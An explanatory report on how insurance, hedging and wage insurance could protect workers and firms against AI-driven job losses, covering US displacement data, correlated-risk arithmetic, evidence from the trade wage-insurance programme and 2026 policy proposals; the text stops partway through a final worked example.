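# Insurance and hedging against AI-driven economic shocks to workers and firms

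## How insurance and hedging work, and what AI could cost workers and firms

Insurance and hedging are forms of risk transfer, in which one party pays another to bear a possible financial loss. An insurer takes a regular payment, called a premium, and promises to pay out if a loss occurs. A hedge is an asset that someone holds because it gains value in the same circumstances that would hurt them. Merchants and farmers have long used such arrangements to protect themselves against shipwrecks and bad harvests, and most rich countries now run public unemployment insurance.

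Artificial intelligence (AI) creates new risks of loss for workers and firms. A clerk may lose a job to software that does part of the work, and the owner of software that gives a customer wrong advice may be sued. Insurers, governments and investors have responded with various arrangements, a few of which are on sale, while others have only been announced or proposed. Whether any of them can work depends a good deal on which kind of loss AI causes and how many people suffer it at the same time.

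### What workers stand to lose

The most obvious harm AI could do to workers is to put them out of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts workers as displaced if they lose a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. According to its *Worker Displacement* (2026), 7.4 million people were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025, including about 3.3 million who had been with their employer for at least three years. The survey classifies job losses only by these three reasons, so it cannot show how many AI caused.

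Laid-off workers may also earn less in their next job, and that loss can outlast their unemployment by years. About two thirds of the 3.3 million longer-serving workers had new jobs by January 2026. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned as much as before or more, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, review a large body of research which finds that earnings losses after a layoff often persist for years. One estimate they cite attributes nearly half of the average drop to technological change, because people who lack the skills for the new jobs in their own occupation take worse-paid work in another. For example, telephone operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work ten years after mechanical switches replaced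 them.

American unemployment insurance covers only a small part of what a laid-off worker loses. It generally pays about half the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Someone on $60,000 a year who spends nine months out of work loses $45,000 in wages, of which the insurance replaces at most $15,000. If they then accept a job at $48,000, the insurance pays nothing towards the $12,000 annual drop in pay.

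The hardest loss to insure is an entry-level job that never opens, because the person who would have filled it has no lost wage to show an insurer. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies job postings and careers, and a group called RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 growth would have produced. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying of the people affected, "They're not being hired in the first place." Past growth is a weak benchmark, and the researchers cite higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, so AI may explain only part of the gap, if any.

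### The evidence so far

AI has not yet put large numbers of Americans out of work. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and that the number of jobs barely changed that month. But the 4.0% rate makes the labour market look stronger than it is. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes that month's fall in the rate to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year.

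Young people in certain occupations are doing worse than workers overall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Since November 2022, it had fallen by about 11%, while employment of those peers had grown by about 10%. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, with little change in layoffs or base pay, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

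These findings are descriptive. The pattern weakens after controlling for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the divergence is sharper in the ADP records than in national surveys.

Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), a regional Federal Reserve bank study, shows that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people in those occupations take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster. Borovičková and Macaluso's *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), also from a regional Federal Reserve bank, finds that job finding fell most among workers with a firm attachment to the labour market in highly exposed occupations. But less-exposed workers account for roughly half of the overall decline since mid-2023, so something besides AI must also be slowing the market.

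By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. It looked at June, July and August 2026, the months when a jump should be easiest to see, and the result held even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both sets of findings can be right, because recent graduates are a wider group than young people in exposed occupations, and someone who fails to get a job in software may take one in a shop and never be counted as unemployed.

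On balance, the slowdown in hiring for exposed entry-level work looks real, but how much of it AI caused is unsettled. Where the damage appears matters most for insurance. A policy that pays on dismissal would have paid little for the slower hiring these researchers measured.

### What firms stand to lose

A firm that uses AI can be sued over what the system produces. For example, a chatbot might misstate a refund rule that a customer then relies on, or a screening tool might reject older applicants. The firm can also lose money directly when a system fails, such as when an AI agent deletes a customer database or a supplier's model goes offline and orders stop. Insurers have long covered lawsuits and breakdowns, but whether generative AI meets their tests for an insurable risk is contested.

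Insurers generally refuse to cover ordinary commercial failure, including business lost to rivals. When a translation agency's clients switch to a competitor's software, the agency loses revenue, but it has had no accident and nobody has made a claim against it. An insurer could hardly tell an agency that lost its clients to AI from one that was badly run, and an owner with full cover would have little reason to fight for customers. An owner who wants protection against this loss has to find an asset that gains value when the rival does.

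### Pooling a risk and hedging it

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 workers a policy that pays $25,000 if they lose their job, and each worker has a 2% chance of claiming in any year. That is close to the actual rate of displacement, since 7.4 million displaced workers over three years is about 2.5 million a year, or roughly 1.5% of a labour force of 170 million. The expected loss on each policy is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, which here is 2% of $25,000, or $500.

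A single household will lose either nothing or $25,000, so the $500 average does not describe its own loss. The insurer expects 200 claims a year, and if one worker's layoff has no bearing on another's, the actual number will fall between about 170 and 230 in nineteen years out of twenty. It can charge each household a little over $500, pay the claims out of the premiums and seldom be surprised. This is called pooling, and it removes most of the uncertainty each household faced, because some policyholders have bad luck in the same year that others have good luck.

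A hedge works without pooling risk across many people. A paralegal might, for example, put $20,000 into shares of companies that sell AI systems. If software takes over much of a paralegal's work and the shares rise by half, the $10,000 gain makes up for some of the lost pay. If AI disappoints and the shares fall by 30%, the paralegal loses $6,000 but still has the job. Nobody has to verify a loss, because the share price doesn't depend on whether this paralegal is out of work. The drawbacks are that the paralegal needs $20,000 to begin with, and that the shares may fall for reasons unrelated to paralegals.

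Pooling reduces a risk, but a hedge only transfers it, so a hedge needs a counterparty who can bear the loss. With AI, such counterparties may well exist. In one scenario from Dynan and colleagues, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than officially projected. After three decades the economy is about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, but some 3 million more people are unemployed or out of the labour force at any given time, and all the extra income goes to the top fifth of earners. The scenario is an illustration, and they assign it no probability. It shows how AI differs from an earthquake, which leaves a country poorer. In the scenario, the losses come with larger gains, but the gains go to different people.

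### What makes a contract pay

A contract's trigger is the condition that makes it pay. Two of the three kinds are indemnity and parametric triggers. An indemnity trigger is a proven loss. A fire policy, for example, pays the repair bill after an inspector has seen the damage. A parametric trigger is a measured event. A contract might pay a city $10 million if an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strikes within 50 kilometres, even if it does no damage.

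An index trigger takes effect when a published statistic reaches a set level. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Democrats introduced in the United States Senate in October 2026, contains one. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), the bill would let unemployment benefits run for 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. The bill is only a proposal, and its sponsors lack a Senate majority.

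An indemnity trigger follows the holder's real loss closely, but somebody has to establish that the loss happened and, if the contract covers only AI, that AI caused it. Dynan and colleagues expect this to be especially hard because AI affects so many parts of the economy at once. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids the problem by ignoring the cause of a layoff. Switching to an index would not solve it. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how hard it is to trace changes in official labour statistics to AI adoption, which is spread across many kinds of workplace. An index contract would probably have to track unemployment or job loss in general.

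This creates basis risk, the chance that a contract's payment does not match the holder's actual loss. If a contract paid $10,000 when national unemployment reached 8.5%, a call-centre worker who lost a job to a chatbot in November 2026, when the rate was 4.0%, would have received nothing. A nurse with the same contract and a secure job would collect the full sum in the next deep recession. In late 2026, unemployment fell as people stopped looking for work, so the rate moved further from the payment level while some holders became worse off.

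### How cover changes behaviour

Moral hazard is the tendency of people or firms to take less care, or make less effort, once they have insurance. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Marinescu and Skandalis which found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits near an end. Similarly, a firm with generous cover for lawsuits over its chatbot might check the chatbot's answers less often.

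Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. The right share is a matter of judgement, and for layoffs it depends on the state of the economy. Landais, Michaillat and Saez, in 2018 work cited in the same review, calculated that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce, because extra effort by one job seeker then does little except put that person ahead of another. Index triggers largely avoid moral hazard, since no single worker can push up the national unemployment rate.

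Adverse selection occurs at the time of purchase, when people who know they are at high risk buy the most insurance. A software tester who has watched the employer try out an automated replacement will want a job-loss policy more than a colleague in a safe department will. Suppose half of the 10,000 workers above have a 1% chance of losing their jobs, the other half have a 3% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. The average is still 2% and the break-even premium still $500, but the cover is worth only $250 in expected claims to the safer half, and many of them will decline it. As they leave, average claims per remaining worker rise towards $750, the insurer has to raise the premium, and more of the safer workers drop out. Public schemes avoid this spiral by making membership compulsory. A private insurer has to find a way to sort applicants by risk or refuse those who seem too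 eager.

### Losses that arrive together

The discussion of pooling so far assumed that one worker's layoff doesn't change the chance of another's. That assumption fails when losses are correlated, meaning that one cause hits many policyholders at the same time. The effect is much larger than most people would expect.

Write N for the number of policies, p for the yearly chance of a claim and L for its size. The variance of a single policy, the usual measure of how far results scatter around their average, is

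σ² = p(1 − p)L²

With p at 0.02 and L at $25,000, the standard deviation σ is $3,500. The variance of total claims is the sum of the N separate variances plus a term for every pair of policies that tend to claim together. If ρ is the correlation between any two policies, the sum comes to

Var(total) = Nσ² [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

When ρ is zero, the bracket equals 1, so the standard deviation of total claims is $3,500 times the square root of 10,000, or $350,000. That is 7% of the $5 million in expected claims. If ρ is 0.05, a correlation too weak to notice by comparing two workers, the bracket becomes 1 + 9,999 × 0.05, or about 501. The standard deviation grows by the square root of that, a factor of about 22, to $7.8 million, or 157% of expected claims.

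Selling more policies does not help:

| Number of policies | Standard deviation as a share of expected claims, independent losses | The same, with a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 171% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 157% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 157% |

If losses are independent, an insurer that sells a hundred times as many policies has a tenth of the relative uncertainty about its total losses. When losses are correlated, relative uncertainty soon levels off at a minimum that depends on the correlation between losses (ρ) and the probability of a loss (p), however many policies the insurer sells.

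The insurer therefore needs capital, the money it keeps beyond its premiums so that it can pay in a bad year. Insurers in the European Union must hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. With independent losses, our insurer would need about $0.9 million. With correlated losses, the amount depends on how the bad years are distributed. In one simple pattern that fits the numbers, 1.3% of workers claim in nineteen years out of twenty, and claims total $3.2 million. In the twentieth year, a common shock leads 15.6% of workers to claim, and claims total $39 million. Average claims are still $5 million a year, but the insurer now needs about $34 million in capital. If its shareholders want a 10% return on that capital, each policy must carry about $340 on top of its $500 in expected claims, compared with $9 when losses are independent.

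Nobody knows how large ρ would be for AI, but there is reason to think it is well above zero. A factory closure hurts one town, and an insurer can protect itself by selling in many towns. Dynan and colleagues instead expect AI to affect workers by occupation in every region of the country, perhaps call-centre staff first and some kinds of lawyer later. Selling in all fifty states would not protect an insurer against that, but selling to many occupations would if AI affected them at different times.

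If demand for a skill fades slowly, retirements and young people's career choices absorb much of the change and fewer people lose their jobs, but if it collapses within a year, the claims all come in together. Firms' losses can also come all at once, because so many firms rely on the same few AI models.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Whether a risk transfer can work depends largely on what triggers payment, who pays, how it changes behaviour, and what happens when everyone claims at once.

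Ordinary unemployment insurance, which has operated in the United States since the 1930s, pays laid-off workers whatever the cause. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether AI was responsible, but graduates who have never had a job are not covered. Employers fund the scheme through a payroll tax, and an expansion to deal with AI could be funded by that tax, by taxpayers in general or by high earners alone. Benefits make people search for work a little less urgently. When claims surged in the Covid-19 recession, Congress temporarily opened the scheme to workers it had never covered, and overstretched state offices made errors and paid fraudulent claims. Payments continued because the federal government could borrow the money. A private insurer facing the same year would have had only its premiums, its capital and any cover it had bought from others.

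## Wage insurance for American workers displaced by trade

Wage insurance is a temporary payment to displaced workers who take a new job at lower pay, the point at which unemployment insurance stops. It covers part of the gap between their old and new pay. From 2002 to 2022 the United States ran a wage insurance scheme for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. The scheme was small and no longer takes new workers, but it has produced the best evidence so far on whether wage insurance helps the people who receive it.

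### How the payment worked

Wage insurance was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that began in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of imports or because production moved abroad. The workers, their employer or their union first had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator, who could demand confidential company records, then judged whether trade had caused the layoffs. If so, workers could qualify if they lost their jobs at that plant between one year before the petition and two years after it. They could draw up to three years of extended unemployment benefits while they retrained. Workers aged 50 or over could instead take the wage insurance, called Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance, which did not require retraining.

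The wage insurance scheme paid displaced workers half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. According to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), the main study of the scheme, a worker could receive at most $10,000 in total and had to earn no more than $50,000 a year in the new job to qualify. Between 2009 and 2011 the limits were $12,000 and $55,000.

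A 55-year-old machinist whose pay fell from $45,000 to $33,000 would receive half of the $12,000 difference, which is $6,000 a year or $500 a month, for a total income of $39,000. The payments would reach the $10,000 cap and stop after 20 months, so the machinist would recover $10,000 of the $24,000 in pay lost over two years. Most recipients never reached the cap, and they collected about $5,600 on average.

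The two-year period started when the worker found a job or ran out of ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Because ordinary benefits usually lasted 26 weeks, someone who took a year to find work had already used six months of the two years.

State officials calculated a worker's old pay from the hourly wage and hours in the last full week of work, leaving out overtime, bonuses and severance, so workers could do little to inflate it. They checked the new pay every month and denied payments to anyone who went back to the old employer. The payments went directly to the worker, and the new employer generally did not know about them.

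### From a 1984 proposal to a closed programme

The earliest proposal for wage insurance that Hyman and colleagues found appeared in a 1984 Brookings Institution book on economic policy. Two supporters of the idea, the economists Robert Lawrence and Robert Litan, returned to it in *Saving Free Trade* (1986). In 2000 a federal commission on the trade deficit favoured limiting wage insurance to people over 50, arguing that retraining helped them less.

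Congress began a wage insurance pilot in 2002, but few workers took part. They had to find a new job within 26 weeks of their layoff and choose between wage insurance and training. Congress made the program permanent in 2009 and dropped the deadline, and by 2021 more than 30,000 people had received payments.

Some supporters wanted to cover every displaced worker, whatever the cause of the layoff. In *Wage insurance*, Litan argued in 2015 for paying half of lost earnings, up to about $10,000 a year, until two years after the layoff. President Obama proposed a broader scheme in 2016, but Congress did not adopt it. Private insurers did not fill the gap either, and Hyman and colleagues suggest that adverse selection is one reason.

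The programme's authority to accept new workers expired on 30 June 2022. The U.S. Department of Labor can no longer approve petitions, and it can help only workers whom it had approved and who had lost their jobs by that date. According to its guidance, wage insurance is among the benefits that are ending, and only Congress can restore the programme.

In March 2026 House Democrats introduced a bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance for seven years. The Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, in *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026), reports that nearly 200,000 workers have petitioned for help since the programme lapsed. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. The US Code, as published by govinfo, now contains the 2002 pilot's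 rules, including the 26-week deadline, so a bill that simply extended the old law might bring back the version that few people used.

The scheme closed before these workers could claim, and they had no contract to enforce. A private insurer would have had to honour policies it had already sold.

### Why the subsidy changes a job search

The lowest wage a job seeker will accept is the reservation wage. To see how wage insurance affects it, suppose the machinist is drawing unemployment benefit of half the old pay when the $33,000 offer arrives. The machinist expects that another six months of searching would lead to a job at $39,000. Counting only the next two years, the choices compare as follows:

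| | Accept $33,000 now | Wait six months for $39,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $66,000 | $58,500 |
| Unemployment benefit | none | $11,250 |
| Total without wage insurance | $66,000 | $69,750 |
| Wage insurance | $10,000 | $4,500 |
| Total with wage insurance | $76,000 | $74,250 |

Wage insurance can make a displaced machinist better off accepting a lower-paying job than waiting for a better one, because the subsidy is larger when the new job pays less.

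Hyman and colleagues express the same reasoning in a standard model of job search. Write w₀ for the old wage, w for the wage on offer and φ for the subsidy rate, here one half. For simplicity, the model ignores the cap and the time limit. A job is then worth

v(w) = w + φ(w₀ − w) if w is below w₀, and v(w) = w otherwise

With φ at one half, an extra $1,000 in the offered wage adds only $500 to the worker's income until the offer reaches the old wage. An unemployed worker receives a benefit b in each period and chooses how hard to search. Search effort λ is the chance of getting an offer in that period, and it has a cost c(λ) that rises more and more steeply. Offers come at random from a distribution F, and β is the weight the worker puts on next period's money compared with this period's. The reservation wage R satisfies

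v(R) − b + c(λ) = [λβ / (1 − β)] × ∫ [v(w) − v(R)] dF(w), taken over all offers above R

The left side is what the worker gives up by refusing a job that pays R, and the right side is the expected gain from continuing to search for a better one. The subsidy raises the left side because it makes a job at R worth more, and it lowers the right side because it narrows the difference between a poor offer and a good one. The two sides are equal again only at a lower R, so the worker accepts jobs they would otherwise have turned down.

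A second condition sets search effort:

c′(λ) = [β / (1 − β)] × ∫ [v(w) − v(R)] dF(w)

The worker increases search effort until the expected gain from an offer no longer justifies more effort. A lower reservation wage, R, makes more offers worth taking and raises that expected gain, so the worker searches harder. Searching harder and accepting more offers both shorten the time out of work.

The lower reservation wage could also trap people in poor jobs. After two years the subsidy ends, and the machinist who accepted at once earns $33,000 instead of $39,000. The moral hazard of wage insurance is that people hold out less for good pay because someone else covers part of the shortfall. Litan thought some Democrats were wary of the idea for this reason.

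The trap is real only if the better offer would have come. Wage offers tend to get worse the longer someone has been out of work, perhaps because skills fade or employers grow suspicious. If the machinist's prospects are declining, taking a job early may lead to better pay than waiting would. The theory cannot establish which effect is stronger.

### What happened at age 50

Hyman and colleagues estimated the effect of wage insurance by comparing workers on either side of its age limit of 50. Comparing recipients with non-recipients would be misleading, because only people who had taken a pay cut could receive the insurance. Two people who lose their jobs at the same plant, one just under 50 and the other just over, should have similar prospects, but only the older one can claim wage insurance straight away. The researchers fitted a line relating later employment and earnings to age on each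 side of 50, and measured the jump between the two lines. They left out workers slightly under 50 who could have reached the age limit while still looking for work.

Researchers linked petitions to the Census Bureau's quarterly earnings records for 24 states and the District of Columbia. The sample covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work and would hide part of any benefit from wage insurance. The researchers therefore made the same comparison among 48,500 workers whose petitions the department had rejected. These workers faced the looser disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Subtracting their jump at 50 from the jump among the 28,000 approved workers should isolate the effect of wage insurance.

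Two years after the layoffs, employment among approved workers was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it. Among rejected workers it was 7.7 points lower. The difference between the two, about 16 points, is the estimated effect at that date. The main results are:

| Outcome | Just under 50, approved petition | Effect of being eligible for wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
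| Employment in the first two years | | up 8 to 17 percentage points, fading to zero after four years |
| Total earnings over four years, without the subsidy | $68,630 | up $18,260, or about 27% |
| Time until the first new job | 5.9 quarters | 1 quarter shorter |
| Found any job within four years | 80% | no detectable change |
| Pay in the first full quarter of the new job | $7,929 | up $338, too small to tell from zero |
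| Changed industry within three years | 63% | no detectable change |

The best evidence on moral hazard is that insured workers' new jobs paid no less on average, although the model predicts that these workers will settle for less. The jobs were not at younger or smaller firms, and pay in them grew no more slowly. Hyman and colleagues attribute this to insured workers returning to work sooner, which let them avoid the worse offers that come later. About two thirds of the earnings gain came from spending more time in work. The researchers also found no sign that workers bunched just under the $50,000 pay limit to keep their payments.

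The effect on employment looks solid, but its size is less certain. About half the estimated effect at two years comes from the drop among rejected workers, so the estimate relies on the assumption that approved workers would have had a similar drop without wage insurance. Results at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change, support this assumption. Approved workers' employment and earnings fell at that age by about as much as rejected workers' had at 50. A chart in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, shows a gain of roughly $10,000 among approved workers before any adjustment for the expected drop.

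The $18,260 also looks large relative to the payments. In an earlier survey, only about 53% of eligible workers had heard of the scheme. The rest could hardly have changed how they looked for work, so the average implies a gain of about $34,000 for each worker who knew, six times the typical payment. The researchers concentrated on firms where they expected many people to claim, and awareness may have been higher there, which would make the implied gain smaller. Their estimates range from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly they select those firms. In a simulation using their search model, the scheme shortened time out of work by about half a calendar quarter, which is half the effect they measured but within the margin of error. The lower end of the $12,000 to $22,000 range is probably the safer guide.

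An earlier paper by the same team, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found weaker results. It compared workers aged 50 to 54 at layoff with those aged 45 to 49, using a sample of 2,030 workers in Virginia. The older group was more likely to be working during the first three years, but afterwards its earnings relative to old pay were the same as or slightly lower than the younger group's. The 2024 study explains that this method understates the effect because employment and earnings after a layoff fall steadily with age, which hides the jump at 50.

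The Virginia records also show that the younger workers were mostly retraining. Both studies therefore compare wage insurance with a programme that paid people to study instead of work, and part of the faster return to work may reflect the time spent in classes. When Hyman and colleagues simulated only 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, the effect on time out of work shrank by less than 7%, but the simulation did not model that class time.

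A June 2024 revision of the 2024 study kept the same headline figures. The study was still a working paper in June 2026.

### How the scheme paid for itself

A worker who returns to a job sooner draws less unemployment benefit and pays more tax. Hyman and colleagues estimate the government's gain at $10,818 per eligible worker over four years, slightly more than half of it from lower benefits. They estimate the cost per eligible worker at about $2,970 in subsidies, which is the average payment of $5,600 multiplied by the 53% who knew of the scheme, plus $149 in administration. The government's net gain was therefore about $7,700 per eligible worker. The scheme still paid for itself when they used only approved workers, without comparing them with rejected ones. Most unemployment insurance policies, by contrast, give recipients between 40 cents and a dollar of benefit for each dollar of net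 public spending.

Wage insurance saved the government money partly because the rest of Trade Adjustment Assistance was generous. With its extended benefits, an extra quarter out of work could cost the government about $5,000 more. Ordinary unemployment insurance payments stop after 26 weeks, and roughly half the workers in the study were out of work for longer than that, so getting them back into a job a quarter sooner would save little in benefits. The extra tax revenue alone would still cover the cost of wage insurance, about $3,100 per worker, if earnings rose as much as the study found.

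### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Two other countries have tried wage insurance, with less success. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75% of their lost pay for two years, which was more generous than the American programme. A 2001 evaluation by Bloom and colleagues, as summarised by Hyman and colleagues, found only modest effects. The sample was small and few people took up the offer, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In a follow-up survey, the main obstacle reported was "an inability to find suitable new full-time work in time".

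Germany's scheme, Entgeltsicherung, paid workers aged 50 or over half of their lost pay in the first year and 30% in the second. A 2016 paper by Stephan and colleagues described an experiment in which some workers were told about the scheme. Awareness rose, but take-up barely did, perhaps because people had to apply before starting the new job. Other German researchers found that job agencies took little interest in the scheme and that workers struggled to get approval for jobs outside collective wage agreements. With so few participants, estimates of the scheme's effect on employment ranged too widely to be of much use.

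Hyman and colleagues think these entry rules may explain the difference in results. The American scheme had neither rule after 2009, and over 40% of eligible workers who found jobs took more than 26 weeks to do so, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. The American pilot had the same deadline and few participants. The explanation is consistent with this evidence, but the schemes also differed in country, year and generosity. A second Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, gives the explanation some support. It topped up the earnings of people leaving welfare, using a fixed benchmark instead of their old pay, and gave them a year to find full-time work. It raised employment and paid for itself.

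### How far the result carries over to AI

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, has called for pilots of wage insurance to prepare for job losses from AI. The American results are the main reason to expect that such pilots might work, but those results apply to people of about 50, whereas the average displaced American worker is about 40. The clearest damage so far in AI-exposed occupations is slower hiring of people in their early twenties, and wage insurance would pay nothing to those who have never had a job.

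Eligible workers changed industry no more often than others did, although supporters had hoped the subsidy would help people move from shrinking industries to growing ones while they learned on the job. Younger displaced workers might be more likely to switch than older ones. Hyman and colleagues suggest that someone with decades of work ahead has more reason to invest in a new field, but no wage insurance study has tested this. Whether workers switch matters a good deal if AI reduces demand for a whole occupation, such as customer support, because returning to work a few months sooner helps less if the new job is also about to disappear.

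The scheme's small scale is a more serious limit. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, and employers didn't know which applicants they were. In a national scheme, employers would know that many applicants had a subsidy, and they could keep part of it by offering lower wages. Job seekers would also compete with one another, and if they all searched harder, the number of vacancies might hardly change. The researchers found that the scheme worked about as well in counties with high unemployment as in those with low unemployment, but this does not show what happens when a large share of job seekers has the subsidy. Litan, who supports wage insurance, accepts that it works less well in a recession, when jobs are scarce.

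The old limits would also exclude many office workers. Someone whose pay fell from $110,000 to $70,000 would have received nothing, because the new job pays more than $50,000. Raising the limits would cover such people, but the payments would be larger, and nobody has measured how better-paid workers respond to them. About a fifth of the workers just under 50 in the study found no job within four years. Wage insurance pays nothing to people without a new job, so it can supplement unemployment insurance but cannot replace it.

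Deciding who qualifies could be even harder. Investigators have approved about 61% of trade petitions since the programme began. They needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and the decision depended partly on which investigator handled the petition. Orders and customs records document imports, but a firm that adopts AI may cut staff for several reasons at once. A scheme that covered every displaced worker would avoid the need to determine the cause, but it would cost more. Litan reported estimates that such a scheme would cost several billion dollars a year near full employment, after savings on unemployment benefits, and several times that in a severe recession. He suggested funding it with a small increase in the federal unemployment tax on employers.

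## Public plans to insure workers against job loss from AI

The trade programme stopped taking new workers in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and Congress has not replaced it. During 2026 economists, AI companies and politicians proposed at least seven public schemes to protect workers from AI, none of which has become law. Some would top up the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs, as the trade programme did, and others would lengthen unemployment benefits or hand out money more widely. They differ most over whether workers should have to show that AI caused their job loss.

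### What the plans would pay, and to whom

Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (autumn 2026) sets out the details and costs of a scheme to protect workers from AI's disruption of the labour market. Litan has worked on wage insurance for four decades, and the earlier proposals show the choices involved in designing such a scheme. Brookings (2005) published one that he wrote with two colleagues when American companies were starting to move office work abroad. It would have covered permanently displaced workers who found new jobs at lower pay, whatever structural change had eliminated their old ones. The plan would have cost roughly $3.5 billion a year, or about $25 per American worker at the time.

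Brookings (2016), a press release, gives two reasons for the version he proposed in 2015. The payments would keep laid-off people in the labour force, and they would strengthen unemployment insurance's steadying effect on the economy, since spending on both rises automatically when more people lose jobs or pay. In these proposals a pay cut triggers the payments, so an official can compare two wages without consulting unemployment statistics or deciding what part AI played.

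Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, published an Economic Policy Framework in June that groups its measures into three tiers by unemployment rate. The first tier covers an economy with unemployment of about 5%, where the headline figures look normal but people are changing jobs faster than they can adapt. It includes wage insurance, a temporary, capped, government-funded supplement for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Anthropic cites favourable evidence from the United States and weaker results from Canada and Germany, but does not specify a rate, cap or duration. The tier also includes tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles when they adopt AI, and investment accounts for all Americans.

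The second tier of Anthropic's proposal would start at about 10% unemployment. Unemployment insurance would then automatically last longer, on the same terms in every state. The proposal would also add monthly payments for basic needs, for people whose benefits had run out and for new entrants who had searched for some time without finding a job. Few other proposals would reach graduates who were never hired. But the payments wouldn't start until unemployment reached about 10%, and hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI has already slowed with unemployment at 4.0%.

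Anthropic would also support rules at this stage to slow how fast firms replace workers. The rules would have to bind every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to those that did not. The third tier, for unemployment above its historical peaks, adds wage insurance with higher caps and a longer duration. Unemployment benefits would gradually move towards one common amount, because it is hard to justify paying people in proportion to their old salaries for years.

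Third Way, a centrist think tank, published a shorter plan in May. In *AI Disruption Plan*, Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose temporary federal payments to cover part of the wage gap when someone "over a certain age" has to take a lower-paid job because of AI. They don't specify the age or the amounts. Their example is a 56-year-old displaced by automation who may not regain their old income through retraining. They would also set a national minimum for unemployment benefits and expand support automatically when layoffs rise sharply.

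Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act is the only one of the seven plans introduced in Congress. It would allow unemployment benefits to run for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, set federal minimum standards, and cover a wider range of workers. Blake reports that the co-sponsors are Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren, all Democrats. The minimum standards matter because state benefits now differ widely. Florida, for instance, has paid at most $275 a week for as little as 12 weeks, or $3,300 in all.

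| Plan | Who could receive it | What they would receive | What would start the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litan's 2015 formula | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | Half the lost pay, up to about $10,000 a year, until two years after the layoff | A drop in pay |
| Anthropic, first tier | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | A temporary, capped supplement | A drop in pay |
| Anthropic, second tier | Unemployed people, including some who have never had a job | Longer unemployment benefits, then monthly payments for basic needs | National unemployment of about 10% |
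| Horwitz and Moller | Workers above a certain age who take a lower-paid job because of AI | Part of the lost pay, for a time | A drop in pay that AI caused |
| Wyden's bill | More kinds of worker than unemployment insurance covers now | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | Unemployment of 8.5% |

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called in April for automatic triggers for public support. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI dividend" the same month. A dividend usually goes to everyone, so nobody has to prove a loss, but each person receives little. Ten billion dollars a year would come to about $38 for each American adult. If the same money went only to the 2.5 million people displaced in a typical recent year, each would receive $4,000.

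The third concerns who runs the system. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that the government put labour unions in charge of jobless benefits and retraining. Belgium and the Nordic countries have long had similar systems, and their union membership is unusually high. An earlier paper, PERI's *Solidarity Insurance*, cites polling in which perhaps half of non-union American workers would join a union if they could, while actual membership is 10%. Unions would have a reason to find people who qualify and help them claim, which would address low take-up, a long-standing weakness of American benefits. The plan would also turn a dispute over insurance into one over union power, making it harder to win a majority in Congress.

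### A pay cut from $120,000 to $80,000

A 52-year-old financial analyst who loses a job paying $120,000 a year and soon takes one paying $80,000 would earn $80,000 less over two years than in the old job.

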